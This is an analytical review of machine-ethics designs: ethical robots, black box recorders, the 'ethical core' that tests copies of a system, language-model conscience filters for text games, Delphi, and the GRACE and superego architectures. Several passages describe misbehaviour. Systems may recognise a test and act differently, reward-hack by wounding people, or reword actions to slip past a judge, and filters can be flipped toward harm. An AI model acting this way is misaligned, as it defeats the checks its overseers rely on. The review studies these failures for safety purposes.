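Here d is the final distance from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 for a robot standing on that button and approaches 1 as the distance grows. Another line of code combined the human's score, q_h, and the assistant's score, q_e, into a total. If the options differed enough, the assistant took the one with the highest total.

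| Version | Total score | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere |
| Competitive | q_e | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive version gained nothing for itself. It differs from the ethical version by a minus sign.

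Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical safeguard in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think it is feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that robots need a governance framework backed by law. Winfield later wrote on Robohub that the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

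The experiment supports the narrower claim well. In this design, one line of code determines the robot's ethics, and anyone who can edit that line controls the robot. Arkin's two-key rule for changing the laws of war in his governor addresses the same danger. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well such a robot could manipulate people, because the red robot always followed the pointing.

The case against building ethical robots at all is weaker. A driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do whether or not it has an ethical layer, and a manufacturer who wanted a manipulative robot could build one without starting from an ethical one. Vanderelst and Winfield would reply that ethical robots need to know much more about human weaknesses and preferences than other robots do, which gives an unscrupulous manufacturer more to exploit. That may be true of a care robot, but it is less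 obviously true of a car.

Few people have had to make the decision yet. Winfield said in 2025 that no ethical robots existed outside research and that he expected none for some years.

### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a recorder in social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder is called "ethical" because its designers think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one, not because it makes moral judgements.

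Data flows only one way, from the robot's sensors, decision-making software and actuators into the recorder. The recorder must not affect the robot's operation, so if it fails, investigators lose their evidence but the robot carries on. Under Goukassian's "No Log = No Action" rule, by contrast, a failed log stops the robot. The draft also suggests that a robot could use its log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but states in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

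The recorder holds three types of record:

- One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives contact details for the person responsible.
- One *data data* record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and the newest.
- Many *robot data* records describe what the robot sensed and did.

The recorder's storage has a fixed size, so once it is full, each new robot data record replaces the oldest one. The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and events such as a user's command when they occur.

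The recorder's capacity therefore limits how far back its records go. The draft's sample recorder contains 400 records, which would cover only about 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. If a care robot kept moving for an hour after its owner's fall, it would overwrite the records that investigators needed most. The draft doesn't require the recorder to freeze its contents after an accident.

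The draft includes this sample of a robot data record, from a two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | Robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields, then the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | Charge left in the battery |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
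| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe | 001:0.05 to 005:0.05 | Infrared sensors 1 to 5 (five separate fields) |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | Infrared sensor 7 |
| irSe | 008:0.05 | Infrared sensor 8 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

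An investigator can check the decision against the evidence here, because two sensors have higher readings than the rest, which fits an obstacle on one side. But the decision field, decC, is optional, as are the reason inside it and the sensor and motor fields. A robot data record could satisfy the draft with little more than its size, the date, the time on two clocks and a checksum. The sample itself lacks one required field, the time on the robot's own clock.

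Even a completed decision field would reveal little about a consequence engine. "Obstacle detected" is an adequate reason for a turn, but to explain why A failed to save H2, an investigator would need the predicted outcomes for all 30 or so actions in each cycle. The engine can also change its decision every half second, so a record every two seconds would capture only one decision in four. A manufacturer could store the predicted outcomes in the draft's free-form fields and log each decision as an event, but the draft doesn't require either.

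The same applies to the changed line in the shell game. The meta data record has an optional field for the robot's version number but no field for its ethical rules. Investigators could still detect an aggressive robot from its actions if the log covered enough of them.

The checksum is a short code computed from a record's contents. If a storage fault changes a digit, the code will almost certainly no longer match. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, so the checksum protects only against accidental damage. Anyone who can rewrite a record can also compute a new checksum for it, and preventing deliberate forgery requires cryptography. The designers had not yet chosen which function to use, and the field has room for only half the digits of the 64-bit value they specify.

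### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, developed the black box and a procedure for investigating robot accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the procedure with an invented case in which an elderly woman named Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard and her care robot fails to call for help.

In the story, the log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub of Rose's smart home, that its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The log has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. Witnesses reported that Rose had not put on her alarm bracelet and that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged the sensors.

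The investigators combine both kinds of evidence using why-because analysis. They link two events only if the second would not have happened without the first, and they include things that should have happened but didn't. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but afterwards failed in one of its main duties. Among other changes, they recommend a backup connection and an alert that goes to an engineer instead of to Rose.

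The case shows well why investigators want both sources, but the designers wrote both the evidence and the solution. The log in the story covers 24 hours, which would take 43,200 records at one every two seconds.

The project then planned to stage accidents with real robots. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an actor play an 85-year-old user. A volunteer playing her neighbour, who had not been told about the accident, would call in, and a healthcare professional playing a paramedic would then attend as if on a normal emergency call. A team from outside the project would have one day to work out what had happened.

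In July 2022, RoboTIPS staged an accident with a care robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Five volunteers acted it out with Pepper, a humanoid social robot that followed a predefined behaviour. An expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the log. They correctly identified the robot's role in the accident.

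In another exercise, one of the volunteers wore a powered upper-body exoskeleton. The case was complicated because people interacted with each other as well as with the machine. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*, the investigators interviewed witnesses, examined the data logs and deduced what had happened "with reasonable accuracy", which suggests that they did not recover every detail. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, was also one of the researchers who had proposed the 2020 protocol, so the team was less independent than intended in the protocol.

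These exercises are encouraging because the organisers knew the true sequence of events and could check the investigators' answer. But they don't show how much the log contributed, because in each exercise one pair of investigators had both the testimony and the log. To measure this, the project would have to give a second team the same witnesses without the log. The Pepper also followed a script, so the exercise was an easy test of whether a log can explain a robot's own decisions.

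### Where the standards stand

The black box document is draft 0.1, a request for comments, and does not require anyone to fit a recorder. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had tested model recorders, including ones for the e-puck and a robot called MIRO. The Responsible Technology Institute reports that RoboTIPS later presented the draft to robotics experts and policy makers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group and asked for suggestions.

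Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) mentions that Winfield helped to draft standards on ethical risk assessment and on transparency. The engineering association IEEE has published the transparency standard as IEEE 7001, so it is further along than the black box draft. It defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, whereas the black box draft specifies a file format.

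### Testing a copy of the system

Arnold and Scheutz pointed out in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018) that a black box helps only after something has gone wrong. They raised a similar objection to emergency stop buttons, which depend on someone noticing the misconduct in time. They proposed an "ethical core" that tests an AI system in simulated situations while the system is in use.

The core runs underneath the AI system, in a layer of software that the system cannot access. A test proceeds as follows:

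1. At a random moment, the core matches a simulated world to what the system's sensors are currently receiving.
2. It copies the whole system and connects the copy to the simulation. The original continues its work.
3. A scenario generator gives the copy a normal goal in a situation that has a clearly right response.
4. If the copy passes, the core deletes or archives it. If it fails, the core stops both versions and brings the physical robot to a safe halt.

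Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that earns credit for each wounded person it reports and learns to earn more by wounding healthy people. A simulated disaster with a few healthy bystanders could expose this behavior before the robot hurts anyone.

The consequence engine simulates the world to choose the robot's next action, whereas the ethical core simulates it to find out what kind of decisions the system makes. The ethical core treats the system as a black box, meaning here a device whose workings nobody can inspect rather than a recorder. It can therefore test a system that has learned its behaviour and contains no explicit rules. However, it does not check each real action, so a harmful one could still occur between tests or in a situation that the generator never produced.

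The test also has to be undetectable. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. They argue that an AI system could not easily cheat like this, because generating a moral problem along with its solution takes far less computation than solving one. But to cheat, a system first has to recognise the simulation, and an unnatural shadow or a sensor with too little noise might be enough for that. Arnold and Scheutz accept that the simulation must be realistic enough to prevent this, which is hard to achieve for a robot in a crowded street or a family home.

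They report no experiment and acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee ethical conduct. They would prefer a system with explicit principles that engineers can verify, as Dennis and colleagues verified the consequence engine. They offer the ethical core for systems where this is impossible. They leave open who would write the scenarios and decide on the right answers.

Their criticism of the black box is fair when it comes to prevention, but their own design would benefit from a good record. When a copy fails a test, the core can save an image of the stopped system so engineers can find out how it changed. If the system passes every test and then injures someone, investigators would need a log of the real event to learn which scenario was missing from the tests.

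## Language models as a conscience for game-playing agents

Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine applied priorities that people had written down. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a conscience filter that had learned its judgements from examples. The filter used a language model to judge the actions of an agent playing text adventures, which are computer games that describe each scene in words and respond to typed commands such as "open door".

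These games are a useful test because an agent can steal and kill in them without hurting anyone, and the games often reward the agent for doing so. When human experts played for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

### Twenty-five games with moral labels

The Jiminy Cricket test suite, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, consists of 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the lines where something morally relevant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying or trespassing is a 1.

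A "bad" label means only that an action has a bad aspect, which something else might outweigh. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenes always agreed on the category and agreed on the degree 95% of the time.

Because the labels are in the code, they register a theft however the player phrased the command. The filter has only the phrasing.

### Scoring "I [action]."

At each turn, a small language model suggests commands, and a second network estimates each command's Q-value, the number of points it will eventually bring. The agent then picks a command at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the Q-value.

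The filter adds a judge, a language model trained on short descriptions of everyday behaviour that people had rated as acceptable or wrong. The software turns a command such as "steal key" into the sentence "I steal key." and the judge returns a score for how immoral it is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the command loses value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the situation in the game, a is the action, f(a) is the judge's score and τ is the threshold. The term in square brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set τ to 0.39 and the penalty, γ, to 10.

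Suppose the agent is in a locked cellar with a guard. The Q-values and scores in this example are invented:

| Command | Q | Judge's score | Q′ | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal key | 4.0 | 0.80 | −6.0 | 77% | under 0.1% |
| ask guard for key | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 17% | 73% |
| turn valve | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6% | 27% |

The penalty makes the agent very unlikely to choose the theft, which was its favourite option. However, the penalty affects the choice only when the judge flags some commands and not others. If the judge flagged all three, each would lose 10 points and the agent would choose as before, whereas Arkin's governor would have stopped the robot.

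The researchers set the threshold so that the judge wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable commands in a sample from the games. They used the games' own labels to set it, so the test was not completely independent of the tuning. The threshold still worked better than subtracting ten times the raw score, which led the agent to commit more immoral acts and make less progress because small errors in the score affected every choice.

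### What a perfect judge would have changed

The researchers ran each agent from five starting points in every game, with up to 100 actions per run. The immorality score is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others in a run. For comparison, they replaced the learned judge with a perfect one that used the games' labels.

| | No filter | Learned judge | Perfect judge | Human expert |
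|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality per run | 3.13 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 14.12 |
| Share of game completed | 3.68% | 3.64% | 3.52% | 100% |
| Immorality per 1% completed | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The learned judge reduced immorality by 39%, lowering it in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables do not support those figures. About half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and in *Starcross* the agent made no progress with or without the filter.

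The perfect judge removed 96% of the immoral behavior, so the agent usually had an acceptable alternative, and the penalty was large enough to make it take one. The agent and the penalty were the same with the learned judge, so nearly all the immoral behavior that remained must have come from that judge's errors. The learned judge was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of test questions. Given one immoral and one acceptable command from the games, it ranked them correctly about 72.5% of the time.

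Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better models of morality could improve behaviour further. They are probably right, but the comparison does not show how much moral knowledge alone would help. The perfect judge also had perfect information, because the labels record what the code does. Even a judge with excellent moral knowledge would make mistakes if it saw only the words "I turn valve."

The filter hardly affected the game score, which suggests that false alarms did little to hold these agents back. But each agent completed less than 4% of the games on average, so they rarely got far enough for a wrongly blocked command to matter. The human experts took few unnecessary immoral actions, yet they averaged 22.76 on immorality when they played from the start. An agent that could finish the games would face a much harder choice between points and good conduct.

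### MACHIAVELLI and steering after training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of actions instead of typing. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, killing and spying, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and the pursuit of power. While the agent is learning to play, the benchmark's "artificial conscience" applies the same kind of penalty as Jiminy Cricket, with separate scores for immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking.

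Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents of this kind on ten of the games and compared them with a new method that steers an agent after training. A set of classifiers reads the scene and each available action and estimates whether the action involves, say, killing. The software then mixes the classifiers' preferences with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

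With α at 0.5, an action with a probability of 80% from the agent and 10% from the classifier ends up with a probability of 45%. In the results below, an agent that chooses actions at random scores 100 on violations.

| Agent | Share of points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7% | 106 | 102 | 98 |
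| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1% | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Using the conscience during training cut violations by about a third and kept 93% of the points, although the agent still committed slightly more violations than a random agent. Steering reduced violations further, but at α = 0.5 the agent lost nearly half its points. At α = 1, its training no longer had any influence and it scored no better than chance.

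Steering is most useful against a single type of violation. Each steered agent targeted one type, and the killing and deception columns show the agents that targeted those violations. Steering needs no retraining, so an operator could change the target daily. But some targets conflict, because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a killing, and an agent steered away from one may do more of the other.

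The agent with perfect labels is less informative here than in Jiminy Cricket because it ignored points and tried only to avoid violations. It still committed some, partly because every option in some scenes is a violation.

The classifiers had an average recall of 89.6%, but they raised many false alarms. The classifier for killing found 94% of the relevant actions, yet the published figures imply that only about one in nine of its flags was correct, and about one in 75 for the unfairness classifier. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this acceptable because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. In an office, people would soon switch off a filter that was wrong eight times out of nine, and classifiers in commercial use can face the same problem.

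The method also works in reverse, and the researchers present this as a way to undo unsuitable training. When they steered the agent that had the artificial conscience towards violations, its killing score rose from 102 to 163 and its deception score from 98 to 162. As in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game, the two versions differ by a single sign in the formula.

### Delphi and its crowd of judges

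Both benchmarks needed a model that could classify behavior described in a sentence or two as right or wrong. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released the best-known model of this kind, Delphi, in October 2021. A user typed in a situation and received a short verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi labeled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Other researchers later used Delphi to guide agents in text games.

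Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by paid online crowdworkers. The bank combines four earlier datasets, including the one used to train the Jiminy Cricket judge.

In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi's accuracy, measured as agreement with the crowdworkers, was 92.8% on examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, and its successor GPT-4 scored 79.5%. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so part of its deficit may have come from unfamiliarity with how the crowdworkers answered rather than a lack of moral sense.

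The crowdworkers were mainly educated white Americans. If most of them share a prejudice, collecting more of their judgements only makes the model more confident in it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. They propose combining learned judgements with general principles of justice that can overrule them, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

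According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children as wasteful but $15 million as acceptable. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

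Another criticism is that the model learned to predict more than moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral psychologists have found no coherent boundary between moral and social norms. That may be a fair description of how people talk, but a filter that applies the same threshold to every "bad" judgment could block an agent's action for being unhealthy or unconventional, even if it wronged no one.

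### What the judge cannot see

In the Jiminy Cricket formula, the Q-value depends on both the situation and the action, but the judge's score depends only on the action, so it can't reflect any fact that the command leaves out. If turning the valve in the cellar floods the next room, where someone is asleep, "I turn valve." still scores 0.05. The judge can just as easily rate a justified action as immoral, since "I kill bear." does not mention the child. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers also take the scene as input, which helps if the scene mentions the sleeping person.

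Commands that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose an agent exploring a cave with a companion enters "take lamp", "climb ladder" and "close hatch". Together, these commands trap the companion in the dark. A judge that scores one command at a time has no record of the earlier ones, and reading the current scene helps only if it describes what happened before. A reviewer with an audit trail could see the pattern, though perhaps only after the companion had been trapped.

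Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting points after an immoral act, which has the advantage that the consequences are already known. Even with perfect labels, the agent's immorality score was 1.26, compared with 0.13 when the penalty was applied before the choice. The deduction was only half a point, so a larger one might have worked better, but the agent would still have had to do harm before learning to avoid it.

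The filter also does not correct omissions. It can make a bad action less attractive, but it cannot make the agent help an injured man whom it would otherwise walk past. Winfield's consequence engine did not have this gap because it scored standing still like any other action.

Finally, the judge's verdict can depend on how a command is worded. In a game that treats "take necklace" and "steal necklace" as the same command, the label in the code marks both as theft, but a judge may well flag only the second. An agent trained with the filter in place would then learn to use "take" instead of "steal", and anyone who read only the judge's scores would mistake this for moral progress.

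### Wording and newer models

Delphi showed this weakness many times. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Newer language models handle rewording better, but other changes still affect their answers.

A filter is sometimes right to change its verdict when the context changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests changes of context that are known to alter human judgements too, such as how closely the people involved are related. A good filter should respond to the fact that a bear is endangering a child, but not to the replacement of a word with a synonym. Many rewordings fall between these two cases, which makes them difficult for an auditor to judge.

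*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) audits how models handle negation. It argues that two paraphrases may legitimately mean different things, so different answers to them do not prove an error. Negation is easier to interpret, because a model that agrees both that a clinic should send a file and that it should not has contradicted itself.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same and varied how the story was told and how the model had to answer. Across four models, verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes but highly sensitive to point of view. This is a serious problem for a filter that reads an agent's own account of what it is about to do, since that account is always told from the agent's point of view.

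Training can make a model's verdicts more stable without stopping it from siding with whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines a model trained to argue about moral cases, with rewards that the model itself assigned. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training, compared with 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented disputes from each side in turn, the trained model still supported whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. It also accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). An auditor who tested only the order of the options would have concluded that the model's judgement had improved.

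The product a model is deployed in may affect its choices more than the wording of the prompt does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context significantly shifted models' choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. The study measured preferences and values, not moral verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence about conscience filters. Still, a judge tested in one product may behave differently in another.

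### Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason and then fail on the next case, so *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning trace. In some of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, a person asks for advice, and in the others an AI system has to act on its own. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. There are 23,018 criteria in total.

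Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important to include) to −3 (critically detrimental). A trace scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. The experts did not have to agree on the right answer. As a check, philosophers wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, and the two sets received nearly the same average score.

Fourteen models from 2025 satisfied these average shares of the criteria:

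| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The gap between the first row and the last is a reason for caution in using such a model as a filter. In one case about AI chess tutors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the link between relying on the tutor and playing worse in the next tournament. A model can avoid harmful advice without noticing such links, for instance by recommending very little. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict the results, so an operator cannot assume that a model that does well on those tests will reason well about a patient's consent.

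The scores should be treated with some caution. Longer traces tend to meet more criteria, and in three of the model families the smallest model scored highest until the researchers corrected for length. For commercial models such as GPT-5, they often had only a summary of the trace to grade. The grader was another language model, chosen partly for its low price. In a check against human experts, it scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches.

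## The GRACE architecture and whose ethics it enforces

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) is a conscience filter that can surround an AI agent of almost any design. A team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and partner institutions published it in January 2026. Like Arkin's governor, it keeps moral rules in a separate component where people can read them. It can start with an incomplete set of rules because a moral advisor corrects it case by case. The designers leave open who that advisor should be.

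### One policy or three modules

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, start from a standard description of an agent. The agent has an internal state b, such as its memory of a conversation. It updates this state with each observation o and then applies a policy π, which turns the state into an action a:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t), a_t = π(b_t)

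In most current systems a single trained network serves as π, so the same numbers determine what is useful and what is permissible. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem and trace four faults to it. Nobody can see the grounds for a decision. Moral constraints that exist only implicitly in the network may fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have no particular rule to dispute. Engineers who want to verify the agent's moral conduct have to check the entire policy. Jahn and colleagues also argue that "useful", "prudent", "legal" and "moral" are different kinds of ought and may not fit on one scale.

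GRACE divides the policy among three modules:

1. The *moral module* picks out the morally relevant facts of a situation and derives which types of action are permitted, such as "protect the patient's location".
2. The *decision-making module* is an adapted version of the original agent. It picks the concrete action that best serves its goal within the permitted types.
3. The *guard* checks whether that action really belongs to a permitted type. If not, it blocks the action, and it can send the agent back to choose again or propose an alternative.

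The argument is convincing about disputes and testing, because a patient cannot object to a billion network weights the way they can to a written rule. It is a weaker case for GRACE in particular, because any separate filter, including Arkin's governor, divides the policy this way. GRACE differs because it specifies what is permitted before the agent chooses, so the agent can plan around it, and because it changes its rules when someone criticises the result.

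### Rules that can lose to other rules

The moral module uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule links a reason to a type of action and holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority applies.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier agent of this kind, which carries a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. It has two rules: wait if someone is on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning. Sometimes the agent can reach the drowning person only by pushing the person on the bridge into the water, so no next step satisfies both rules. If neither rule has priority, the software picks one at random.

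If it waits, a "moral judge" reports that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The software then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule, so it no longer picks at random when both apply.

In GRACE, the advisor's correction is a triple, (a, φ, P), where a is the action the agent took, φ is the type of action the advisor expected, and P is the reason. The reason lets the software write a rule that applies to every situation in which the same reason holds, whereas a correction that said only "that was wrong" would cover just the one case.

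### A patient on his way to the park

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical language-model therapist, TherapAI, and add that they do not endorse hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. It starts with two rules:

- Rule 1: if information is private, protect it.
- Rule 2: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This rule outranks rule 1.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The moral module classes his location as private and finds no explicit wish, so only rule 1 applies. The assistant therefore cannot tell an ambulance where he is, and it does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses no private information. The patient gets no help, although every module has worked as designed.

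The advisor sees this and sends the triple (did nothing; report the risk of harm; the harm was foreseeable). The moral module first checks whether reporting was among the permitted types. If it had been, the other two modules would be at fault. It was not, so the moral module adds rule 3: if harm is foreseeable, report it. The new rule gets priority over every rule that applied in the criticised case, here only rule 1.

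Later a message arrives with the same announcement and a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

| Rule | What triggers it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect private information | His location | Loses to rule 3 |
| 2. Follow the patient's wishes | "Do not intervene" | Permitted |
| 3. Report foreseeable harm | His stated plan | Permitted |

Rules 2 and 3 conflict, and nobody has ranked them, so both types of action stay on the permitted list. The decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is or what best serves the therapy. In the example, it decides to report and proposes a phone call. The guard would reject a call to any non-emergency number.

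GRACE therefore leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the network whose opacity it was built to address. An ethical audit trail would record that both options were permitted, but not why the agent chose one over the other.

The advisor can rank the two rules afterwards, but only a wrong choice produces the triple. If the assistant happens to report the danger, the advisor has nothing to correct, so the rules stay unranked and the outcome for the next patient depends on the network again. An advisor may also supply rules in advance, so a careful operator would presumably simulate many such cases before any patient used the system.

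A single correction can also apply too broadly. A patient who says he will get drunk on Saturday is also announcing a foreseeable harm, so rule 3 would make the assistant report it until an advisor narrows the rule. When another rule overrides rule 1, it does so completely, and none of the remaining rules limits the report to what the ambulance crew needs. Even if the assistant decides to respect the patient's wish, "protect his location" is not on the permitted list.

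### Deciding what counts as "respecting privacy"

The guard has to decide whether a concrete act belongs to a moral category. Jahn and colleagues distinguish primitive actions, such as dialling a number or generating the next few words, from action types, such as protecting privacy. Moral reasons concern action types, so whether there is a moral reason to produce a particular string of words depends on what type of action producing it would be.

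The guard can check the phone call by looking up the number in a list, but a sentence is much harder to check. Suppose the patient's sister asks how he is, and the assistant drafts the reply "He's gone to his usual place." A stranger would learn nothing, but the sister knows which park it means. To classify the sentence, the guard would have to know who will read it and what she already knows.

The formal definition does not address this difficulty. It defines an action type as a "decidable predicate", a condition that some procedure can always settle as true or false. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the check may be exact in some applications and "probabilistic at best" in others, and that the guard may need neural components to interpret what it observes. For text, that would probably mean a classifier with its own recall and false-positive rate. The logic's guarantee that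 an action is permitted would then hold only if the classifier had labelled the action correctly.

Even a classifier that judged 99% of messages correctly would have about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one message in a 50-message conversation, assuming its errors were independent.

The earlier agent did not face this problem because Baum and colleagues assumed that it already had a list of the steps that begin each type of action in every situation in the grid. They leave teaching the agent to learn this connection to future work. The bridge world has six possible steps, whereas the number of possible sentences has no practical limit.

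There is a similar gap at the other end, where the moral module has to extract reasons from what the patient writes. "I will hurt myself" is clear, but a patient who writes that he won't need his Thursday appointment any more may mean the same thing, or he may have a new job. If the software misses the danger, rule 3 never applies, much as the rule on cultural property would not apply if Arkin's robot failed to recognise the cemetery.

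### What exists so far

The evidence for GRACE consists of two proof-of-concept programs, one for agents that learn by trial and error and one for language models. The designers say these show the approach is feasible. The TherapAI cases are worked out on paper.

Jahn and colleagues are building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces usefulness and increases computing time, how reliably the agent follows it, and how well the system takes in advice from real human overseers. The last may matter most, because the rules can be only as good as the advisor's corrections. Baum and colleagues had already noted that human feedback may be inconsistent. If one advisor ranks reporting above the patient's wishes and another does the opposite, a strict ranking cannot include both orderings.

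### The superego agent, with rules the user picks

A different design gives most of the choice to the user. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a "superego" that reads an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. Users select "Creed Constitutions", written sets of rules for things like a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and choose how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A prototype marketplace is meant to let people publish constitutions and adapt those of others.

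Each plan passes through these checks:

1. If it violates the universal ethical floor, a set of baseline rules that users cannot switch off, the superego blocks it.
2. If it violates none of the user's constitutions either, it goes ahead.
3. If it violates a rule that the user has set to the highest level, the superego blocks it.
4. If the guidance is ambiguous or contradictory, the superego asks the user.
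5. For lesser violations, it suggests an alternative that complies.

The order of the third and fourth checks is a problem. Suppose someone planning a family feast sets a vegan constitution and a religious one to 5, and the religious one calls for lamb. Any menu, with or without lamb, violates one of them. The published procedure blocks every menu before reaching the step for asking about the conflict, although the accompanying text says that conflicts should lead to a question.

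Watson and colleagues tested the superego on two benchmarks that other researchers had built. HarmBench supplied prompts that people had written to trick models into harmful answers, and AgentHarm supplied harmful and benign tasks for agents.

| Measure | Model | Alone | With superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (HarmBench) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
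| | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused (AgentHarm) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100%, later 96.6% |
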